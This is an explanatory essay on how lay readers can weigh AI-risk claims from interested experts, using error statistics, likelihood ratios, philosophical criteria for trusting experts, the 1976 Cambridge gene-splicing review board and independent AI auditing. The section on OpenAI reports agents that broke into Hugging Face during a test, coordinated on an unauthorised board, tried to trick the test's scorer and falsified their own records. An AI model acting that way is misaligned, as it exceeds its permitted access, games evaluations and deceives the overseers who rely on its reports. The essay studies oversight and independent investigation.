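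For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters to find better questions. They produced 75, chosen because the answers would shift people's estimates of AI risk. Long tasks seem to be a promising subject for such questions. In METR's pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), participants had to suppose that AI was already better than human researchers at month-long open-ended projects. On that assumption, experts gave a 20.5% chance, and superforecasters an 18% chance, that AI development would speed up threefold. Neither group thought they would learn much from AI beating people at day-long tasks, since many already expected that by 2027.

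The next batch of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the experts at 9%. If he does, the superforecasters will have been badly wrong about the speed of AI progress for a second time. That would not show that the experts were right about extinction, because the two groups disagreed about extinction even when they assumed AGI would come.

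## How should a non-specialist weigh a knowledgeable source that has an interest?

Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so readers have to decide now how far to trust the forecaster. Insiders usually know more but may lean towards the answer that suits them, while outsiders may have no stake but know so little that their estimates are often far off. Statisticians have a formula for comparing these two faults.

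### Bias and random error

Suppose an insider and an outsider each estimate what percentage of a set of security tests each of several AI models will pass. The insider helps to build the models, and her estimates are on average 15 points too high, which is her bias. Her errors typically vary around that average by about 10 points, which is her spread (the standard deviation). The outsider has no bias, but he knows less and his spread is 20 points. All the numbers in this example are invented.

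The usual measure of overall accuracy is the mean squared error, the average of the squared distance between estimate and truth. It has two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

The variance is the square of the spread.

| | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 15² = 225 | 10² = 100 | 325 |
| Outsider | 0 | 20² = 400 | 400 |

The insider is more accurate overall, although she is biased and the independent person is not. He would be more accurate only if her bias were more than about 17 points, because the square of her bias would then exceed 300, the difference between their variances. If he had only read the headlines and his estimates had a spread of 40, she could have a bias of 35 and still be more accurate, with a mean squared error of 1,325 compared with his 1,600. So a conflict of interest is not enough reason to prefer a source without one.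 The likely size of the bias and how much the independent person knows also matter.

A reader who knows that the insider's estimates run 15 points high can subtract 15 from each. That leaves a mean squared error of only 100, far better than the outsider's. But suppose he knows only that her estimates are off by 15 points, and thinks they are equally likely to be too high or too low. If he subtracts 15 and they were too high, the error falls to 100. If they were too low, they end up 30 points too low and the error rises to 1,000. The average is 550, compared with 325 if he leaves her estimates alone, so he would do better not to adjust them.

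So a non-specialist who cannot tell whether AI companies play the danger down or talk it up does not know which way to correct the companies' overall view of the risk. Their narrower claims are easier to correct. A company benefits from looking both capable and in control, so it makes sense to discount its claims that its models are capable and that it can control them. These two corrections push an estimate of the danger in opposite directions, because less capable models would usually be less dangerous and less controllable ones more dangerous.

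Nobody can measure anyone's bias or spread on the question of an AI catastrophe, because there are no outcomes to compare the estimates with. Outsiders may be biased too, since sceptics such as Shermer and Pinker have audiences and reputations to consider.

### Asking more people

A reader can also average several outsiders. If four outsiders each have a spread of 20 and their errors are independent, the errors partly cancel, and the mean squared error of their average is 400 ÷ 4 = 100. Averaging insiders helps less if they share a bias. With four insiders whose random errors are independent, the mean squared error would be 250, of which 225 comes from the shared bias and 25 from random error. Adding more insiders could not bring it below 225.

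But outsiders' errors are seldom independent. If the correlation between any two outsiders' errors is 0.5, someone who guesses too high will tend to have company, and the mean squared error of the average is

400 × (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 4) = 250

That is no better than the four biased insiders. Adding more outsiders hardly helps, because the error can never fall below 200.

People who do not work in AI are likely to make the same mistakes as each other, because most of them learn about it from the same news stories and films. Field suggests that public discussion often presents the danger as a cartoonish one, in the style of *The Terminator*. A thousand people who took their idea of AI from that film are all relying on one source, and so is someone who dismisses the danger because the film was silly.

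*Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011), describes how shared sources misled Americans about climate change. She cites an analysis in which nearly 60% of articles on the subject in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* suggested uncertainty about whether it was happening or what caused it, compared with 9% in newspapers in New Zealand and Finland. Americans also tended to live near people who shared their politics and to choose media that agreed with them, so when they asked a neighbour for a second opinion, they often heard the same view.

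Insiders read the same papers and move between the same few companies, so their errors are probably also correlated. It can help to ask people who tend to err in different ways. In the invented example, a simple average of the insider's and outsider's estimates has a mean squared error of about 181, lower than that of either estimate alone, provided their random errors are independent.

### Statements against interest

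An insider's statement can be good evidence when it goes against her interest. Suppose, again with invented percentages, that a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a company's new AI system is seriously dangerous. The company's staff have reasons to be reassuring, so they publicly warn about only 30% of dangerous systems and 5% of safe ones, and reassure the public about the rest.

Among 1,000 such systems, 100 would be dangerous and 900 safe. The staff would warn about 30 of the dangerous ones and 45 of the safe ones. Of those 75 systems, 30 would be dangerous, so a warning should raise the reader's estimate of the chance that a system is dangerous from 10% to 40%. The staff would reassure the public about the other 925 systems, 70 of them dangerous, so reassurance should lower the estimate only to about 7.6%. Reassurance is weak evidence because the staff would usually give it whether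 a system was dangerous or safe.

A statement's strength as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely people are to make it if it is true than if it is false. For the warning, this ratio is 30% ÷ 5% = 6.

Now suppose warnings are also profitable, perhaps because investors assume a dangerous system is a powerful one. The staff might then warn about 60% of dangerous systems and 50% of safe ones. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.2, so a warning raises the estimated probability of danger only from 10% to about 12%. The table also includes a safety researcher whose donors fear AI and who warns about nearly every system.

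| Who is speaking | Warns if dangerous | Warns if safe | Estimate after a warning | Estimate after reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who lose by warning | 30% | 5% | 40% | 7.6% |
| Staff who gain by warning | 60% | 50% | 11.8% | 8.2% |
| Researcher with worried donors | 95% | 70% | 13.1% | 1.8% |

The researcher's warning is worth little, but if she says that a system is safe, the reader should pay attention.

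How much weight an AI company's warnings deserve depends on whether the company gains by frightening people, which is in dispute. Judging one statement at a time is easier. A company may gain from saying that its next model will be frighteningly powerful. It is harder to see what Anthropic gained when Evan Hubinger said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo risked his OpenAI stock to stay free to criticise the company, so money is probably not why he warns people.

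Someone who makes a sacrifice to give a warning can still be wrong. The calculation assumes that the staff can tell a dangerous system from a safe one. If they cannot, they will warn about both equally often, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reader's estimate should stay at 10%, regardless of what they sacrificed.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other on a subject the novice does not understand. He lists five kinds of evidence:

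1. the arguments each expert gives
2. whether other experts agree
3. how "meta-experts", people qualified to assess experts, rate them, which includes their formal credentials
4. their interests and biases
5. their track records

Novices can check some parts of an expert's argument but not others. Much of the argument about AI risk is in plain language, and anyone can follow the paper-clip machine story, but it takes a specialist to judge whether a particular way of training a model makes it more honest. When novices cannot check a claim, Goldman suggests watching how the experts argue. If one expert answers every point and the other answers none, the first probably knows more.

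A quick, smooth reply may show only that the speaker is practised at debating. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, goes further and expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert is also good at debating. This is a serious problem in the dispute over AI, because many of its best-known participants, including Pinker, Shermer and Alexander, are professional or very experienced writers.

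Agreement among experts is much weaker evidence if they are copying each other. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Hearing a claim from a hundred followers gives nobody more reason to believe it than hearing it from the guru alone. Goldman uses likelihood ratios to show that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree when the first expert is right than when he is wrong.

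In the invented example, one warning from an employee who loses by speaking raised the reader's estimate from 10% to 40%. A second, fully independent warning would raise it to 80%. But suppose the second employee signs four out of five of the warnings that the first one signs, whether or not the danger is real. Then her signature adds no information, and the estimate should stay at 40%. The 1,300 or so people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* worked at a small number of companies and had probably heard many of the same arguments. Even though they were not simply copying each other, their signatures are much weaker evidence than 1,300 independent opinions would be.

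Experts can influence each other and still add evidence. Goldman says it is enough if the second expert has looked for flaws in the first one's reasons and would have disagreed if she had found any. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gave 272 specialists in AI risk a chance to do this. They used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings and reasons over several rounds, see what the others have written and can revise their answers. On average, the specialists gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took no further precautions. (A financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, so these figures cannot be compared with estimates of extinction.)

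Anonymity makes it harder for a famous participant to sway the others, and people can check the written reasons. But a reader who sees only the final figures cannot tell whether the specialists examined each other's reasons or drifted towards the average. They also rated only the risks they specialised in, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may be particularly worried about their own subject.

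Levy doubts that outsiders can ever judge whether experts are independent enough. Scientists constantly have to rely on each other, so a biologist who accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust is behaving sensibly, and telling sensible trust from herding takes detailed knowledge of the field. Levy is probably right about the finer judgements, but a novice can still find out whether two groups of experts used different evidence or have the same employer.

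Credentials are hard to use in this debate because they mostly certify skill at building AI. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have all won the Turing Award, but they disagree about the danger. No comparable qualification exists for judging AI risk, and people do not agree on who should award one. Brooks would presumably trust people who have made AI products work, while Yampolskiy would trust safety researchers. Levy points out that a novice who wants a meta-expert to settle the matter faces the same problem in choosing the meta-expert.

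Goldman advises a novice choosing between two experts to trust the unbiased one if only the other has a reason to mislead. In the debate over AI, both experts often have such a reason. He also describes a bias that can affect a whole field, whose members may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to attract funding. Novices would find this hard to detect, because the experts they might ask belong to the same field. Critics could make this complaint about both safety researchers seeking donations and AI companies seeking investment.

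Levy adds that dishonest people can make the same accusation against honest ones, as climate sceptics do when they say scientists are chasing grants. He thinks a novice cannot judge which side's interests distort its views more. But a novice can at least compare how much some people have at stake, such as an engineer who owns stock and a magazine publisher who sells subscriptions.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Most people cannot work out whether a solar eclipse will occur over Santa Fe on a given day in the next century, but anyone there on that day can see whether the astronomers were right. People can check predictions about AI the same way once their dates arrive. For example, Brooks's record gives readers good reason to listen to him about robots.

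But it is a large step from there to catastrophe. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, participants with better records on short-term questions were no more or less worried about the long-term risks than the others. And nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes. Levy makes the more general point that disputes tend not to last when a clear track record could settle them.

### Anderson's criteria

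Anderson wanted to show that people with a high-school education and access to the web can judge whom to believe about climate change without judging the science themselves. Her criteria overlap with Goldman's, but she pays more attention to how experts behave. The table lists her four questions and the main difficulty in applying each to AI risk.

| Question | What Anderson looks for | Difficulty with AI risk |
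|---|---|---|
| Is this person an expert? | A place on a scale of eight levels, from laypeople up to the leaders of the field | There is no agreed field to lead |
| Is she honest? | No conflicts of interest, faked data, misleading statistics or misrepresentation of opponents | Most people with inside knowledge have a conflict of interest |
| Does she answer to other experts? | Sharing data, submitting work to peer review, responding to refutations | Companies keep much of the evidence private |
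| Do trustworthy experts agree? | Reviews of published research, surveys of experts, joint reports | Experts' estimates of catastrophe vary enormously |

In a climate change survey that Anderson cites, agreement that people were warming the planet rose with expertise, reaching 97% among climatologists actively publishing on the subject. On AI risk, the pattern depends on which expertise one measures. In Field's survey, the most worried people tended to know more about AI safety but slightly less about machine learning. Anderson's scale would put Hinton, Bengio and LeCun on the top level in machine learning, but many machine-learning researchers would not recognise some of the leading figures in AI safety as experts at all.

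Her question about answering to other experts works better. She imagines an evolution denier who says there are no fossils of transitional species. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils that runs from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, with the nostrils gradually moving to the top of the head. The denier repeats his claim. Someone who knows no anatomy can still see that he has not answered the palaeontologist.

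Readers can test both sides of the argument about AI by checking whether each answers the other's objections. Suppose a sceptic says that people could switch a dangerous system off, and a safety researcher replies that it might have copied itself to other computers. The sceptic should then explain why it could not have done so, or how people would find the copies. Similarly, a safety researcher who says that AI could kill everyone should explain, if asked, how it would reach people in remote places. This test helps readers identify people who ignore objections, but it does not show who is right when both sides respond to each other's arguments, as Pinker and Alexander have.

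Peer review is a less reliable guide in AI than in climate science. Anderson distrusts people who publicise a claim in the press before making their case to other experts, or who refuse to share data for no good reason. AI companies often announce results themselves and withhold the details. They sometimes have a good reason, such as when the details would help someone build a weapon, but outsiders cannot easily tell a good reason from an excuse.

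Anderson advises suspending judgement until trustworthy experts reach a consensus. They have not reached one on the probability of an AI catastrophe. Even after three rounds of seeing each other's reasons, the specialists in Saeri and colleagues' study differed sharply over how likely the worst outcomes were. But there may be a consensus on the weaker claim that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed with it, though people who already cared about safety may have been more likely to reply. A reader could accept that claim and suspend judgement about the probability of catastrophe.

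A government that suspends judgement and waits for experts to agree before regulating AI has still chosen not to regulate it for now. If it cannot decide whether the superforecasters or the AI experts in the 2022 tournament were closer to the truth about the risk of extinction, it has no grounds for acting as if that risk were zero.

People also apply criteria like Anderson's unevenly. She describes an experiment in which Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people the photographs and impressive credentials of supposed climate authors. The credentials stayed the same whichever position an author took. Among participants who valued equality and community, 89% accepted an author as a trustworthy expert if he said global warming was a high risk, but only 51% did if he said the risk was low. Among those who valued hierarchy and individual freedom, 23% accepted him if he said the risk was high and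 86% if he said it was low. A reader can guard against this by deciding how much a Turing Award or a stake in a company should count before finding out which side its holder is on.

Levy thinks results like these reveal a deeper problem, which is that people use such criteria mostly to extend their trust from sources they already believe to new ones. Someone who starts out trusting the wrong people will use the same criteria and end up trusting more of them. He would stop looking for a general method and try to improve whom people trust in the first place. His objection is strongest when both sides have excellent credentials and answer each other's points, as they do on the overall risk from AI. It is much weaker when a commentator has no relevant knowledge and ignores every reply.

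### Should readers judge arguments on merit alone?

Some people would say it is a mistake to pay so much attention to who is speaking when readers could be examining the argument. An argument that AI is dangerous does not become invalid because the person making it owns stock in an AI company. Mizrahi also argues, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, that experts are open to much the same cognitive biases as novices, and that when the evidence is uncertain their judgements are not significantly more likely to be true. If so, the fact that an expert believes a claim is a poor argument for it. But the experts in the 2022 tournament predicted the next two or three years much better than educated members of the public did, so Mizrahi's conclusion does not hold for every kind of uncertain question.

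The objection holds for arguments that readers can check themselves. If someone multiplies the probabilities of several steps together, her salary doesn't affect whether the multiplication is correct.

Most arguments about AI also contain claims that readers have to take on trust. Suppose an employee of an AI company says its new model is safe to release because it refused all 500 dangerous requests in a test. A reader can ask whether refusing 500 requests is enough to show the model is safe. But he has to take her word that the requests were difficult and that the company didn't run another test that went badly. Because she has an interest in the release, he has good reason to want someone else to confirm those claims.

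A source with an interest can also mislead by leaving things out, without saying anything false or reasoning badly. A defence lawyer may give ten sound reasons to doubt that her client is guilty and never mention the fingerprints. Goldman points out that a novice usually does not know what evidence would undercut an expert's argument, so he cannot notice that it is missing.

A reader can judge the reasoning on its merits and reserve suspicion for claims that rest on the speaker's word. Brooks sells a different kind of robot from the humanoids he criticizes, but that hardly matters when he says that humanoid robots cannot get up after a fall, because anyone can ask their makers for a demonstration. His interest matters much more when he says that his own company's robots "just work".

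## Can expertise and independence be combined?

To check an AI company's claims about its systems, a person needs both expertise and independence from the company, and few people have both. An institution can try to combine them by letting outsiders question experts, employing experts outside the companies, or making companies submit to audits. How well this works depends on who has the knowledge, who pays, who controls access to the evidence, and who decides what to do about it.

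### A citizens' jury on genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared creating a dangerous germ by accident. In 1974 many molecular biologists agreed to postpone some of the potentially hazardous experiments. Two years later the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, issued safety guidelines. These ranked laboratories by how strictly they contained their organisms, from P1 to P4, the strictest.

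Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in the crowded city of Cambridge, Massachusetts. Several of its own biology professors objected, and a newspaper story brought the dispute to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for a car park (Scheffler, 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*). After two public hearings in the summer of 1976, the city council banned the research for three months and asked for a review board.

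The city manager, James Sullivan, told the council why he had looked for impartial residents to fill the board (City of Cambridge, 1976). He decided against appointing supporters and opponents of the research because he expected them to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Biologists would have understood the subject, but the council was involved only because biologists disagreed about the danger, and he thought it would be extremely difficult to find any without preconceived views. He also worried about letting "scientists who have a self interest in experimentation" control it.

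He chose nine laymen, as Cramer, in *Sullivan Names Nine Residents to Sit*, reported at the time. They included a former mayor who ran a business, a structural engineer, a nun from a Catholic hospital and a former city councillor. (Accounts differ on how many served to the end. Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually*, counted eight in January 1977, and Cambridge Day, looking back after fifty years, counts seven.)

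According to Cambridge Day, none of the board's members had experience of biological research. But two were doctors, one of them a specialist in infectious diseases, and another was a public health nurse, so the board knew a good deal about how infections spread. The board was also not completely neutral. One member, Sheldon Krimsky, a sociologist at Tufts University, was close to Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that had demanded public participation in decisions about the research.

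The board worked like a jury. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that the members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25. Sullivan had given them two months, but they took more than four. They could hire scientific consultants if he approved, and could ask the universities for laboratory plans and safety committee reports. This process gave them time to learn to discuss gene splicing competently without being able to do it themselves, which Collins and Evans call interactional expertise.

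They agreed unanimously that the research could go ahead in P3 laboratories, under the NIH guidelines and some extra precautions. The council adopted almost all their recommendations by nine votes to none on 7 February 1977. Vellucci voted in favour after his own proposal for a complete ban failed, according to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*.

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required laboratories to train their staff, report unusual illnesses and try to detect whether the experimental organisms were surviving in workers' bodies. Experiments at the P3 containment level had to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Each institution's safety committee had to include a technician and a member of the public with no ties to the institution. The law also set up a city committee to inspect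 laboratories and banned the most hazardous experiments.

### Did the Cambridge board do a good job?

Scientists on both sides praised the board. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, said that the board had educated itself very well and "exercised sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, was also impressed, though he thought the rule about weakened bacteria was stricter than it needed to be. The board's chairman, Daniel Hayes, answered that the NIH might later allow riskier experiments in P3 laboratories, and that the rule would cause researchers little trouble.

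Hayes told Dalton that the board had taken its extra precautions from other groups' reports. The rule about bacteria, for example, came from a study at the University of Michigan. So the members only had to compare safeguards that experts had proposed and choose between them. For people who have never worked in a laboratory, that is a much more realistic task than inventing safeguards themselves.

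The board also thought its independence had affected its deliberations. Its members wrote in their report, which Scheffler quotes, that they had never had to consider the "empathy factor", meaning concern that the universities would lose funds or good researchers if the city banned the work. A panel of biologists would have found that concern hard to ignore, since some of those researchers would have been their friends.

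The rules did hinder researchers. David Baltimore, a Nobel Prize-winning virologist at MIT, complained to his provost that the city had forbidden experiments the NIH allowed. Harvard's biologists had to borrow laboratory space elsewhere until their own building was ready. Melvin Chalfen, the city's health commissioner, was unsympathetic and thought that a lack of organisms safe enough for their experiments gave researchers a reason to create some.

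Cambridge Day reports that nobody has since linked a public health crisis to recombinant DNA research, in Cambridge or anywhere else. This supports the board's decision to let the work continue, but it also suggests the extra precautions may have been unnecessary, because places without them had no disaster either. The board could not have known this in 1976, and its precautions were a small burden compared with an epidemic.

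George Church, a Harvard geneticist who was a young researcher during the debate, told The Harvard Crimson that people had both overestimated and underestimated the danger. Almost everyone talked about accidental leaks and ignored the possibility that someone might engineer a germ on purpose. Sullivan had asked the board whether the proposed research could harm the city's health, which did not prompt anyone to consider bioterrorism. A panel on AI could make a similar mistake if its sponsors asked only about accidents.

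The oversight was hard to keep up. By the spring of 1979 the city's committee had lost so many members that it could no longer enforce the rules, and Scheffler found that a 1978 ordinance had repealed them by accident. The rules were revived because the biotechnology company Biogen wanted to open a laboratory in Cambridge and preferred strict, settled rules to the risk of a new public row. In neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules, 200 residents turned up to question another company, Genetics Institute, which then abandoned its plans there.

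About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in Cambridge. Being near Harvard and MIT probably attracted them more than the rules did, but the rules did not drive them away.

A lay panel on AI would find some parts of the job harder than the Cambridge board did. In Cambridge, scientists who disagreed with each other were free to testify, and the city had the authority to close the laboratory. AI companies keep much of their evidence private, some of their staff have signed contracts that restrict what they can say, and hardly any city could stop a company from training a model. But a panel might do well with a similarly narrow question, such as whether a hospital should use a particular AI system and under what safeguards. The Cambridge board did not have to estimate the chance that genetic engineering would wipe out humanity by 2100, and a hundred hours of hearings would not have prepared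 it to do so.

### Expert bodies outside the companies

Another approach is to employ AI experts outside the AI companies. The broadest effort is the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed. More than 30 countries, along with the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, nominated members of its advisory panel, so no company or single government chose the whole panel. Bengio is known for his concern about catastrophe, but having so many contributors and advisers makes it harder for his opinion to dominate. The report's main limitation is that its writers review existing research and do not test models themselves, so they usually don't know about results that companies have not published.

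The UK's AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023, tests AI models, sometimes before their release. Taxpayers fund it, so its staff do not need the companies' money. But no British law obliges companies to give the institute access to unreleased models, so it relies on them to do so voluntarily. The government also has its own interests. It wants AI companies to invest in Britain, and in 2025 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI about using AI in public services.

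METR, the non-profit that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, depends mostly on donors. Its listed donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Security Institute. It also earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office. It has taken no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones, though it makes heavy use of free access to their models.

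These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest but not every indirect one. METR has also received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which largely advises Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. He would lose money if METR damaged the company's reputation. There is no sign that this has affected METR's work, and many of its donors have no such stake.

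### What outsiders found at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. They spent six days at the company and published their findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The table shows what they could and could not establish.

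| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many agents were involved? | About 1,200 used a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 joined the attack |
| What did they want? | Mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it |
| Did they try to hide what they did? | Yes. They looked for ways to falsify their own records, and about 7% of the records contained small falsifications |
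| Was this part of a wider pattern? | Outside the agreed scope |
| How did training produce this behaviour? | Outside the agreed scope |
| Were OpenAI's safeguards good enough? | Outside the agreed scope |
| Would its planned fixes work? | Outside the agreed scope |

The answers to the first three questions are valuable, and nobody could have worked them out from the company's press releases. The investigators read the agents' private reasoning and found that some recognised the attack was outside their assigned task but joined in anyway. They also found that a mistake in the test had given many of the agents impossible tasks.

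The investigators could also check OpenAI's records for omissions, which someone who only reads a company's report cannot do. At first OpenAI gave them about 285 records, which its staff had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators pointed out that this selection was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much larger set. They then took 100 of the agents' messages at random, looked for the records of the agents that had written them, and concluded that their records covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the messages.

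But there was far too much material for three people to read. Many of the records ran to millions of words or word fragments, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the analysis, using GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, when one agent disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as harmless, GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but they could not rule out that it had lied.

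OpenAI paid them nothing, in line with METR's usual policy, but gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. They could not examine the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down and said that its own researchers could not use it either. They also had no direct access to the company's computers and had to ask for each set of data.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from Wijk and colleagues' report, except the general terms of the arrangement. It limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although their private version had more than a hundred. They say they lost nothing else that mattered to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

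### The price of access

Wijk and colleagues say in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected their decisions while drafting, editing and agreeing what to remove. They stand by their main conclusions. Their unusual candour makes them more believable, but it also shows that refusing a company's money does not make an evaluator fully independent of it, since METR still needs AI companies to let it in again.

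One reader blamed OpenAI for this, not the investigators. In a comment under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong, he objected that the company had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. He wanted AI companies to give investigators the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash, and suggested that the law might have to require this after serious incidents.

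The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had called for a more ambitious investigation, to find out whether particular training runs had caused the misbehaviour and whether the company's remedies would address the cause. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months. It also thought shorter investigations could establish basic facts sooner, and the six-day investigation at OpenAI did.

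People inside the companies can reasonably say that no outsider can judge their systems without access. An outsider who hadn't seen the records could not have known that the agents were trying to trick the scorer. But this is a reason to give competent outsiders access rather than leave the judgement to insiders, and it doesn't mean the company should set the terms. The NTSB also needs inside knowledge, so it asks the manufacturer's engineers to help gather the facts, but it does the analysis itself and the manufacturer has no veto over its conclusions.

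A company has good reasons for some restrictions, because an outsider might leak valuable research or lose it to thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that let them use AI models at its expense, and that in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A company could fairly require an evaluator to improve its security before seeing an unreleased model, but security does not justify keeping an embarrassing finding out of a report.

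### People who have worked on both sides

Evaluators need staff who understand the newest AI models, and many of those people have worked for AI companies. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. Geoffrey Irving, the AI Security Institute's chief scientist, worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barnes writes in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that the companies' arguments that their models are safe increasingly depend on training details. METR therefore has to compete with those companies on pay to hire people who might otherwise join them.

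Former insiders know what to ask for and can tell when an answer is evasive. But they may be more lenient toward old colleagues, or toward a company whose stock they still own. People who hope to work for an AI company later also have a reason to be lenient. As far as anyone knows, no one on the Cambridge board had that conflict of interest, since none of them hoped to work in a genetics laboratory.

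An evaluator can require its staff to sell their stock, and can keep them off investigations of a former employer. It could also make them wait a year before joining a company they have evaluated. A long wait would protect the evaluator's independence but deter some of the people it most needs, particularly if their skills go out of date quickly. It makes sense to apply the strictest rules to the people who write the conclusions. Someone who only explains how a training method works could have closer ties to the company, as the manufacturer's engineers do in an air-crash investigation.

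### Promised and required audits

Until recently, outside evaluators worked inside AI companies only at the companies' invitation. In his September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having them there permanently. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

An evaluator who stays at a company for months could follow a model through its training, which the three investigators at OpenAI had neither the time nor the permission to study. But she would also spend every day with the people whose work she was evaluating. If an hour of role-playing was enough to bias people in the auditing experiments, months inside a company might have a stronger effect. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, as would having someone who had never worked on site review their conclusions.

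The value of these promises depends mostly on details such as who pays the evaluators, whether they can publish without the company's approval, and whether the company can dismiss them. If the company can dismiss them after an unwelcome finding, they have the same reason to be tactful as Wijk and colleagues had.

At the end of September, Donald Trump and executives of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House. It calls for each company to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It could still make a difference, because a company that has publicly agreed to an audit will find it awkward to refuse one. But an external auditor may not be independent, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace a strict one with a more agreeable one.

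Legislators can deal with some of these problems. In Illinois, SB 315 concerns outside audits of AI developers. In California, AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, would have AI auditors register with a state agency. A register makes it easier to find out who is doing this work, but registered auditors may still depend on the companies for business. A government could remove that dependence by collecting a fee from every large developer and assigning the auditors itself.

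An audit law also needs competent people to enforce it and a penalty for ignoring their findings. Cambridge's ordinance set a fine of $200 a day and allowed the health commissioner to close the laboratory. Harvard could have afforded the fine, but closing the laboratory would have stopped the research.
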